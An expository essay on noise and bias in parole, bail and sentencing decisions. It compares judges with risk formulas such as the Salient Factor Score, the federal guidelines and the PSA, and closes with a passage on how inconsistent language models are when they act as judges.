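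The interviewers may have been somewhat better than this suggests, because the results leave out the 15% of prisoners the board did not release, whom the interviewers presumably thought most dangerous. Their ratings also did better at predicting how serious new crimes would be. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the rating of "assaultive potential" had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, compared with 0.45 for past heroin use, recorded as yes or no.

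Dawes and colleagues conclude that a human impression should be an input to the formula. An interviewer could rate how much he or she likes a prisoner, and the data would show whether the rating deserved any weight. They urge people to "use their heads to improve their models" rather than combine judgment and formula case by case. This is good advice where outcomes are available. It is more demanding than the army's rule, which gave the closing judgment half the weight in every case. But it can't help with a fact too rare to appear in the data, such as a threat made at the hearing.

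Human ratings also add noise to the formula. Suppose interviewers' scores for the same recruit typically differ from the average by one point on each of six traits. If their errors on different traits are unrelated, they largely cancel out, and the average of the six scores is off by only about 0.41 points (1/√6). But if an interviewer who scores a recruit too high on one trait tends to do so on the others, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the average is off by about 0.76 points, and most of the benefit of using six scores is lost. Scoring each trait on separate evidence is meant to reduce this correlation, but it doesn't stop a generally harsh interviewer from giving low scores on every trait.

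### Early and late overall judgments

Kahneman recommends delaying the overall judgment because people form impressions too fast. He told Duke that interviewers settle on a view early and spend the rest of the interview justifying it, so most of the interview adds little information. A judgment made after the separate scores at least draws on facts that interviewers did not select to fit their first impression.

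The explanation is plausible, and dozens of studies have found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones. But those studies don't isolate the effect of delaying the overall judgment, because structured interviews also use better questions and scoring. To test the delay alone, researchers would need two groups who answered the same questions and gave the same ratings, with one group recording an overall judgment first and the other last.

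A judgment made after seeing the formula's figure can also do harm if it replaces that figure. In one experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, people guessed which baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them that a simple rule, choosing the player from the higher-placed team, was right 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than people who knew less about the game, apparently because they used the rule less often, and neither group did as well as the rule alone. Psychologists who adjusted a diagnostic rule had also failed to improve on it. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested this in only a few settings. Newer studies of judges who are allowed to override a score are more directly relevant.

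The army's formula gave the interviewer's closing judgment a fixed weight, so a bad impression could change the final score only by a limited amount. Blattberg and Hoch's mix of model and manager had the same safeguard.

Another way to limit the damage is to let a formula settle only the clear cases. At the University of Oregon, Dawes found that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the psychology admissions committee had rejected, without excluding anyone the committee had accepted. Before relying on the screen, he tested it for another year. He told his colleagues that they were seeing only applicants who had passed it, but secretly included some who had failed and seemed to have other strengths. None of these applicants received ratings high enough for a chance of admission. Louisiana's parole law also uses a score to screen people out, but its screen would have failed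 the same test, because the board had unanimously released Alonzo Allen, who had the moderate rating that now blocks parole.

### The arithmetic of an equal mix

A fixed weight makes it possible to calculate how much noise a formula removes. Let the final figure be half the formula's figure, *F*, and half the judge's own, *J*:

final figure = ½*F* + ½*J*

Every judge of a given case gets the same *F*, so only the half that comes from the judge's own figure can differ between them. This halves the spread between judges and cuts the variance to a quarter. In general, giving the judge's figure weight *w* multiplies the spread by *w* and the variance by *w*².

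In case 3 of the earlier example, Judges A, B and C gave sentences of 5, 9 and 10 years. If a formula gives 7 years, the final sentences are 6, 8 and 8.5 years, and the range shrinks from 5 years to 2.5. Across all three cases, the variance falls from 3.11 to 0.78 and the system noise from about 1.8 years to 0.9.

Averaging the judge's figure with the formula's only works if judges don't change their own figures to offset the formula. Judge C, who wants 10 years, can still get 10 by writing down 13, since the average of 13 and the formula's 7 is 10. If every judge does this, the noise is as large as before. A court that wants the full reduction should record the judge's figure before revealing the formula's. The army avoided much of the problem because its interviewers had little reason to care about any one recruit.

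The reduction is also smaller if *F* depends on the judge's own ratings, as it did in the army. If *F* and *J* are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mix is 75% of the original instead of 25%.

Less noise doesn't guarantee less error either. The judges in the example gave sentences that were one year too long on average, and their mean squared error was 4.11. Mixing in a formula that is always correct cuts the bias to half a year and the error to 1.03 (0.25 from squared bias plus 0.78 from noise). Mixing in a formula that is always four years too long raises the bias to 2.5 years and the error to 7.03, even though the judges agree much more closely.

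A parole decision is yes or no, so a smaller spread in risk estimates helps only if it brings members to the same side of the threshold. Suppose three members put a prisoner's risk at 20%, 30% and 50%, and the board releases people below 35%. If the formula gives 18% and each member averages it with their own estimate, the results are 19%, 24% and 34%, and all three would release him. If the formula gives 32%, the averages are 26%, 31% and 41%, and the third member would still vote against release.

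### Parole tables from Burgess to the federal grid

Parole boards had formulas of this kind long before Kahneman's interviews. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man got one point for each factor that put him in a group that violated parole less often than average. In one of Burgess's tables, the violation rate was 1.5% among men with 16 or more points and 76% among men with fewer than five.

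Those figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess used the same men to decide what earned a point and to test the result. His equal weights were less of a problem, as Dawes's later work showed. Several of the factors also depended on human impressions. Prison staff sorted men into social types such as "hobo" and "farm boy", and another observer might have sorted them differently.

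Burgess offered the table as information for the parole board. Illinois began giving its board such predictions in the 1930s, and the board could ignore them. A violation rate also did not indicate how long a prisoner should serve.

In the early 1970s, the US Board of Parole, which became the US Parole Commission in 1976, worked with the researchers Don Gottfredson, Leslie Wilkins and Peter Hoffman and adopted a grid with the seriousness of the offence on one side and a risk score, the Salient Factor Score, on the other. Each cell gave a range of months that a prisoner with good conduct should normally serve.

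The 1981 version of the score ran from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for better risks. A 24-year-old robber might score as follows:

| Factor | His history | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | Two | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier terms in custody of more than 30 days | One | 1 | 2 |
| Age at the offence | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Free of such terms for the past three years | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| On probation, on parole or escaped at the time | No | 1 | 1 |
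| History of heroin dependence | No | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 10 |

A score of 6 counted as "good". Robbery was in the fifth of eight categories of seriousness, for which the grid set a range of 36 to 48 months for a prisoner with a good score and 60 to 72 months for one with a "poor" score of 3 or less. The hearing examiners could go outside the range, but they had to give the prisoner specific written reasons.

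The ranges came largely from the board's own past practice. Gottfredson and his colleagues worked out how long prisoners with each combination of seriousness and risk had typically served, then set a range around that figure. The grid therefore resembled Goldberg's model of the judge, but built from a whole board's decisions, and it too preserved any mistake that all the examiners had been making. A high share of decisions inside the ranges would not prove much about the grid's effect, since many would have fallen there without it.

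The predictions were only modestly accurate. Dawes and colleagues cite work by Gottfredson, Wilkins and Hoffman in which formulas based mainly on criminal record correlated at about 0.30 with parole violation. Examiners using the grid could also still be inconsistent, because they had to judge how serious an offence was, and rating it one category higher could add a year or more. But a prisoner could see which cell of the grid he had been placed in and challenge it, which is difficult to do with an overall impression.

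### Frankel and the federal sentencing guidelines

In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), Judge Frankel called judges' almost unchecked sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable". He described two men without criminal records who had cashed counterfeit cheques. One got 15 years in prison for a cheque of $58.40, and the other got 30 days for one of $35.20. Frankel wanted a permanent commission to write sentencing rules, and a checklist that would give each factor a numerical grade where possible. He also suggested using computers as an aid to orderly thinking.

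Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 and abolished federal parole for new offences. The commission's guidelines took effect in November 1987. They combine 43 offence levels with six criminal history categories to set a sentencing range. The top of the range may generally exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

The young bank robber from the 1979 survey shows how the calculation works under more recent versions of the guidelines. Robbery starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds 2 levels and seriously injuring a victim adds 4. If the judge finds that he played only a minor part, that subtracts 2 levels, and a guilty plea normally subtracts another 3. The result is level 21, which means a range of 37 to 46 months for someone with no record. The judge still has to decide what counts as a minor part or a serious injury, but each decision changes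 the level by a known amount.

At first the guidelines were binding. A judge could depart from the range only for something that the commission had not adequately considered, and a higher court could review the departure. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) used the random assignment of cases to measure how differences between judges changed. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93.

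The gap between judges fell by a third as a percentage of the average sentence but by only a fifth in months, because sentences became longer. The figures imply an average of about 29 months before the guidelines and 35 after. Some of the improvement may have come from other laws, such as the mandatory minimum sentences Congress introduced for many drug crimes in 1986, which also leave judges less room to differ. Before the guidelines, the Parole Commission had evened out some of the differences in time served, so the gap between judges' sentences may overstate the differences prisoners experienced.

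The Second Circuit exercise suggests that pattern noise was the bigger problem. The guidelines may have done more to reduce it, but comparing judges' averages can't measure that reduction.

### After the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they let judges raise the maximum sentence based on facts that no jury had found. As a remedy, the Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the guideline range, but they can choose a different sentence if they explain why. The ruling left the formula unchanged but made its result an intermediate step in the judge's decision.

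Differences between judges grew. The economist and legal scholar Crystal Yang (2014) compared federal judges within the same courts before and after the change. Under binding guidelines, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences about 2.8 months longer than an average judge would have given. Under advisory guidelines, the gap roughly doubled. (Her measure is not the same as that of Anderson, Kling and Stith, so the months in the two studies are not comparable.)

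This is fairly good evidence that much of the earlier consistency came from the rules being binding. Advisory guidelines may still have some effect, because judges still start from the range and many sentences still fall within it. The added differences may not all be noise, since some judges may now be giving proper weight to facts that the guidelines had kept out, such as an offender's youth.

### Charging decisions and cases that only look alike

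The range depends on the crime of conviction, and prosecutors choose the charges. They can drop a count or decline to mention a gun in return for a guilty plea. Kate Stith, a co-author of the 1999 study, became a prominent critic of the guidelines. In *Fear of Judging* (1998), she and the federal judge José Cabranes argued that the guidelines had moved power from judges to prosecutors. Differences between prosecutors are much harder to measure than differences between judges, because prosecutors rarely have to explain a charge, while judges explain their sentences in open court.

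The commission anticipated some of this. Under its rules, judges consider what the offender did, including related conduct outside the charges, which makes it harder for a prosecutor to set the guideline range through the choice of charge alone. But judges depend largely on the prosecution and defense for the facts, and the two sides may have agreed on a version. A mandatory minimum sentence attached to the charge also overrides a lower guideline range.

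Prosecutors' choice of charges can greatly affect sentences. Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr (2014) followed federal cases from arrest to sentence and found that black men received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white men arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges, especially those with mandatory minimums, could explain at least half of the gap. A study that compared only people convicted of the same offence would have missed that part of the gap, because it would have taken the charge as given. The finding is at least as strong an objection to mandatory minimum laws as to the guidelines, and Congress could repeal the minimums and keep the guidelines.

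Other critics object that the guidelines produce too much uniformity. The legal scholar Stephen Schulhofer argued in 1992 that excessive uniformity had become a bigger problem than disparity. In drug cases, the sentencing range depends heavily on the weight of the drugs, so a courier who carried a package once can start at the same level as the dealer who owned it. The guidelines allow a limited reduction for a minor role, but while they were binding, a judge who thought the reduction too small could do little more.

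Crack cocaine was the most criticised example. Until 2010, federal law imposed the same five-year minimum for 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the guidelines originally used the same 100-to-1 ratio. Every judge who applied the rule treated crack defendants, most of whom were black, with the same severity. In statistical terms that is bias, which a noise audit would not have detected. In 2007, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Kimbrough v. United States* that judges could sentence below the guidelines because they disagreed with the ratio itself. Some did and others did not, which probably explains part of the growing difference between judges that Yang measured.

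## What happens when a judge can overrule the score

After *Booker*, federal judges could reject the guideline range, and their sentences varied more from judge to judge. Bail judges have almost always been free to reject a risk score, and two detailed studies of how they use that freedom seem to contradict each other. In one, the judge's decisions led to fewer needless demands for cash bail than following the score alone would have. In the other, most judges did worse than the score.

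### A randomised trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation before choosing between cash bail and a signature bond. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the results are interim.

The judge went against the PSA in just over 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when able to see it, but the judge's decisions were not significantly more accurate.

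Despite the problem of selective labels, the researchers could measure the change in needless cash bail. The two groups were formed at random, so each should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 75%. If 60% of the group without the PSA got signature bonds and stayed out of trouble, another 15% got cash bail needlessly. If 58% of the group with the PSA got signature bonds and stayed out of trouble, 17% got cash bail needlessly, an increase of two percentage points. The true share is unknown, but the increase would be the same for any share because it cancels out when the groups are compared.

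The PSA had little chance to improve accuracy because it changed so few decisions. If it only moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18. Even if two-thirds of those changes were improvements, the error rate would have fallen by less than two percentage points.

Nobody in the trial let the PSA decide cases alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. When the judge gave a signature bond against the PSA's advice, they could see what happened next. When the judge imposed cash bail against its advice, they couldn't, and had to allow for the best and worst possibilities. Most disagreements were of the first kind, which kept the range fairly narrow. The PSA alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly in substantially more cases, with no clear reduction in signature bonds that ended in a new arrest. (A language model given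 the same facts was also harsher than the judge.)

The judge clearly did better than the PSA alone if we count needless cash bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio the comparison is ambiguous, but the PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

This doesn't mean the judge was good at spotting the PSA's mistakes. When the PSA recommended cash bail, showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly improve the decisions. The researchers found that the best rule was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, which would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

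### Sixty-two judges in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's own formula, a points table similar to the PSA, recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode the formula in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

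Some judges prefer to release more people than others, so the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who follows the formula's ranking but uses a different cutoff will have the same rate of misconduct (new arrests and missed court dates) as the formula, while a judge who ranks defendants better will have a lower rate.

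Judges had detained some of the people the formula would release, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They used differences between judges, who receive cases more or less at random within a shift. For the defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, where everyone's conduct would be observed. Some judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data. Repeating this at many scores gave the misconduct rate under the formula for every release rate the judges had chosen.

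On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the formula and that 69% did worse than a judge who released the same number of people at random. The misconduct rates help explain the second figure. About 15.9% of the people whom judges released missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, including those in jail. So the people judges detained were apparently slightly safer, on average, than those they released.

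The claim about random release is the less certain of the two. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, but the 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. The 90% estimate is more precise, with a standard error of six points, and it changed little when the researchers extended the line in other ways.

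The finding also held when the researchers allowed for judges caring about some kinds of misconduct more than others. The results were similar when missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests were each considered alone. When the researchers weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't justify their overrides by citing other aims, as a sentencing judge could.

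Money bail complicates the result because the study counted defendants as released if they paid and as detained if they didn't. Of two people with the same bail amount, one may be released and the other detained because only one has savings. Some of what looks like a judge's poor prediction of misconduct may be a poor guess about who can pay. That is still a failure of the bail decision, but better risk estimates alone would not correct it.

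### What the better judges did

About 10% of judges did better than the formula, apparently not by luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise.

The data on each judge are too noisy to rank all 62 reliably, so Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups by how likely each judge was to do worse than the formula. The better group had misconduct rates about 1.5 points below the formula's, while the weaker group's were 3.5 points above. The two groups had similar experience and politics, and overrode the formula about equally often. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

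The groups also treated the facts in the formula in much the same way. The researchers modeled each group's decisions from those facts, much as Goldberg had done with his psychologists, and the two models performed almost identically. But the better judges beat their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Apparently the better judges were adding useful private information and the others were mostly adding noise.

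Judges in this city generally decide from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could check some of the private information. The weaker judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct particularly well. They gave less weight to warnings that do predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the person might threaten others. In a survey, they also ranked race and other demographic facts as more important than the better judges did. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

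The better judges were also more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and less likely to set money bail. Some of their advantage may come from these conditions, which could have kept people out of trouble, rather than from choosing the right people to release.

After judges heard the case of someone accused of committing a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before recovering. This is direct evidence of occasion noise, because a different judge had usually released that person and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. The fall was concentrated among the weaker judges, with no detectable change among the better ones.

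The weaker judges' predictable use of the facts in the formula and the report accounted for only about one of the 3.5 points by which they trailed the formula. A court that wanted to train its judges would therefore know some habits to discourage, but not most of what separates a good judge from a poor one.

### Why both studies can be right

The two studies asked different questions, as the table shows.

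| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 37,855 |
| Comparison between judges | None | 62 judges |
| Systems compared | Judge alone, judge with the PSA, PSA alone | Judge with the formula, formula alone |
| Release rates | The PSA is harsher than the judge | Equal for judge and formula |
| Errors counted | Needless cash bail, and new arrests after a signature bond | New arrests and missed court dates among people released |

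The release rate probably matters most. The Dane County trial tested the PSA's predictions together with the county's rule about when to ask for cash, and a harsh rule can make accurate predictions look bad. Suppose 100 people each have a 35% chance of a new arrest, and the formula estimates this correctly. Signature bonds for all would lead to 35 mistakes and cash bail for all would lead to 65, so a county that attached cash bail to that score would add 30 mistakes even though the predictions were accurate. The mid-Atlantic study removes this effect by holding the release rate fixed, so it tests only how well the judge and the formula rank defendants.

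The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against letting that recommendation decide cases. It is weak evidence that the judge predicted risk better than the PSA, because a more lenient rule based on the same scores might have done as well as the judge or better.

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic study saw the formula's score, so the study can't show whether seeing it helped. The judges trailed the formula by 2.4 points, but they might have trailed by more if they hadn't seen the score.

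Ben-Michael and colleagues do not compare one judge with another. If most judges are worse than a formula and a few are better, a study in one courthouse could favor either the judges or the formula, depending on who sits there. The hearings also differed. In the mid-Atlantic city, they took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely involved a prosecutor, so those judges had little chance to learn anything the report left out.

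### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to consider a defendant's risk category and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a court officer a reason over the phone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The economist Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges set money bail much less often at first, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and even this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose a little. Supporters had hoped the scores would let courts release more people without reducing public safety, but her results offer little evidence of that.

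Albright used the same law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk category and now had to consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the category in about 80% of cases. She also estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

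She also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a formula to see that they are low risk, yet lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points.

The recommendation had a large effect, but judges still often rejected it. Before the law, they released 32% of defendants without money bail, and a 50% increase would bring that to about 48%. So judges probably still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law advised against it. Later figures in the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* are consistent with this, with nearly 60% of the state's cases subject to money bail.

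### Sentencing in Virginia and parole in Pennsylvania

Virginia's sentencing guidelines include a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes and recommend alternatives to prison for those who score low. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac evaluated it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

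Young defendants were one reason for the disappointing result. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the formula gave young people high scores. Judges often treated them leniently anyway, because they think young people are less to blame for what they do. These decisions would count as prediction errors in a study that looked only at later arrests, although many of the judges probably knew the risk and accepted it. The mid-Atlantic figures are easier to interpret because bail judges there are allowed to consider only risk.

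In the most encouraging study, from 2017, the criminologist Richard Berk evaluated machine-learning forecasts that Pennsylvania's parole board had begun to use. The forecasts distinguished prisoners likely to be arrested for violent crimes from those likely to be arrested for other crimes. They did not seem to change the share of prisoners the board released, but they did change which ones. On balance, the evidence suggested that arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes fell.

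Berk had helped to develop the forecasts, and his comparison approximated a randomised trial but wasn't one. Still, the result is plausible, because in the older Pennsylvania research interviewers' ratings barely predicted who would fail on parole. A board with such weak information has more to gain from a formula than a bail judge who already sees the main facts of a criminal record.

### Uneven use of the score

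A formula reduces noise only if judges give its result similar weight. Suppose two judges both put a defendant's risk at 40% and detain anyone above 30%. Without a formula, both would detain him. Now suppose a formula puts his risk at 10%. The first judge averages that with his own estimate, gets 25% and releases the defendant. The second ignores the formula and detains him, so the score has created a disagreement.

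Decisions may have remained inconsistent in several places where judges could overrule the score. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that judges vary widely in how readily they release low-risk defendants, even when they have scores and recommendations. In Kentucky, the policy centre's report is subtitled "Where Kentuckians Live Determines Whether They Stay in Jail". In Virginia, Brandon Garrett, Alexander Jakubow and John Monahan found large differences between judges and courts in how often low-risk offenders received alternatives to prison.

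Before the 2019 settlement in Harris County, Texas, judges did not follow the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to a federal judge's findings cited in *Judging Risk*. An appeals court upheld the ruling that the county's bail system violated due process, partly because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice.

The mid-Atlantic judges all saw scores from the same formula, but their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Defendants' misconduct rates also varied by judge, with a gap of 6.6 percentage points between judges near the top and bottom of the range. Differences in how many people the judges released did not fully explain this gap. Level noise therefore remained large in a city that had used risk scores for more than a decade.

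None of these findings proves that scores made judges less consistent. To test that, a researcher would need to measure how much judges disagree on comparable cases before and after a court adopts a score, or randomly choose which judges see it. The Dane County trial randomised cases instead, and Berk's evaluation looked at the board's decisions rather than differences between its members. The evidence shows that courts can't assume a shared score will produce similar decisions.

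Judges may also override the score more often for some groups of defendants than for others. Kentucky's judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, according to Albright. Some of these decisions may have rested on relevant facts that the score left out. Where they didn't, the freedom to override allowed unfair treatment that a binding rule would have prevented.

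### Too much deference and too little

People can rely on a formula too much, which researchers call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. A judge's override rate alone is not enough to show either mistake, because the right number of overrides depends on how often the formula is wrong and whether the judge can tell when it is.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues demonstrated automation bias in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had none. When the aid failed to report a problem, participants using it were more likely to miss the problem than those without an aid. They also sometimes followed the aid's wrong advice when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

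Errors in calculating sentencing recommendations offer a similar test. Bushway, Owens and Piehl, whose research Albright describes, found that recommendations officials had mistakenly set too high or too low still affected the sentences. The errors would not have influenced a judge who looked only at the facts of the case.

The mid-Atlantic judges also responded to the label. At the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. But the judges still released more than half of the defendants recommended for detention.

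People can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied call screeners at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, who decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. A technical fault had caused the computer to show some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, which probably helped them notice the errors. A bail judge who spends less than five minutes on a case may not notice a wrong score.

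The opposite mistake, trusting a formula too little, seems at least as common. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), people who had watched a formula make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat a person. They seemed to forgive people's mistakes more easily than a formula's.

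In 2018 the same researchers published a possible remedy. Participants forecast students' test results and earned more for better forecasts. In one experiment, fewer than half of those who had to choose between a formula's unchanged forecasts and their own chose the formula. Among those who could adjust its forecasts slightly, about seven in ten chose it. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, and even two percentile points was enough. Participants who could make these adjustments also forecast more accurately, largely because the limit kept them close to the formula.

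This suggests that people want some control over the result but don't need much. That is easier to apply to a prison sentence, which a judge can shorten by a month, than to bail or parole, where the choice is release or detention. A parole board could let members adjust the risk estimate within limits. But even a small adjustment could change the outcome for a prisoner near the threshold for release, and the limits would keep members from helping a prisoner far from it, even if his estimate was badly wrong.

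Judges also have more reason to be wary of a score than participants in a forecasting game, who lose only a small bonus if they follow a bad forecast. A judge has to defend the decision in public, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, notes that scores can misrepresent a person's risk in ways that damage the legitimacy of the officials who rely on them.

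### Blame

Albright explains deference by judges' concern about blame rather than their trust in the formula. In her model, a judge compares the expected blame for setting money bail with the expected blame for being lenient. The first is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the criticism for jailing someone. The second is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the criticism for releasing someone who then misbehaves.

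Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. The criticism for a bad release is 10, and the criticism for jailing someone is 3. The expected criticism is then 2 for leniency (0.2 × 10) and 1.5 for money bail (0.5 × 3), so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends leniency. If the release goes wrong, the judge can point to that recommendation, and the criticism falls to 6. The expected criticism for leniency drops to 1.2 (0.2 × 6), so the judge releases the defendant even though the estimated risk hasn't changed.

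Kentucky allows a test of this idea because its judges could already see the risk categories before the recommendation arrived. The recommendation still had a large effect, even in cases where the low risk was obvious, which suggests it did more than give judges information. It may have protected them from blame, but they may instead have treated it as a statement of what the legislature thought right, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

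Anecdotes from elsewhere also suggest that blame plays a role. In New York City, some judges pointedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A lenient judge can therefore be less exposed to blame when the recommendation was to release than when it was to detain.

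What the software recommends may then matter as much as how well it predicts. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

If judges defer to an algorithm to avoid blame, they should follow its recommendations to detain more closely when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

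## Language models as a source of judgments

The scores in the courtroom studies came from fixed formulas, so the same recorded facts always produced the same number. Judges now also consult large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from a lot of text and can write answers to almost any question. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner cited surveys suggesting that a majority of federal judges use AI tools in some way. One appeals judge had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Unlike a points table, a language model can read a whole parole file, but it may give different answers to the same question.

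### Why a model can change its answer

A points table only requires addition, whereas a language model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most probable piece, which should make the answer repeatable.

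In practice it often doesn't. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest that the cause may be rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A company's servers may differ in their hardware or in the order in which they do the calculations. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation because the companies keep the details private.

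A model's judgment also depends on how someone phrases the question. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as graders of other texts and found that rewording the request changed their verdicts more often than repeating it did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models comparing two answers tend to favour the one they read first. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), informal spelling and similar changes flipped 12% of one Llama model's verdicts but only about 2% of a GPT model's. None of these three studies used legal cases, but the order and wording of the facts in a parole file might have similar effects.

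### Each model as a different judge

The three kinds of noise also apply to language models if each model, or each version of a model, counts as a separate judge. It is level noise if Claude recommends longer sentences than Gemini on average, and pattern noise if they rank the same offenders differently. Occasion noise is the variation among one model's answers to the same question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a model agreed with itself about 86% of the time and with other models about 76% of the time, so switching models changed the answer more often than rerunning the same one.

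The wording of prompts is harder to classify. A court that uses one fixed prompt for every case avoids noise from wording, although a different prompt might have made all the recommendations harsher. If each judge writes their own prompt, the model can give different advice about two people with identical records, and an analyst would see this as a difference between judges.

When a company updates its model, it is like replacing every judge in a courthouse overnight. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new version can differ from the old one in its overall severity, in how it ranks items, or in both, and that newer versions are not consistently harsher or more lenient. If a new version adds six months to every sentence, the court can subtract six months, but this kind of adjustment can't correct a change in how two prisoners rank against each other. The paper recommends testing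 a new version on a saved set of cases before using it for anything important.

Formulas have a related weakness, because developers can often build many that are equally accurate overall but give particular people different scores. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009. Even if a prison system uses only one formula, a prisoner's score may depend on which of the equally accurate ones was chosen.

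### Repeated and reworded legal questions

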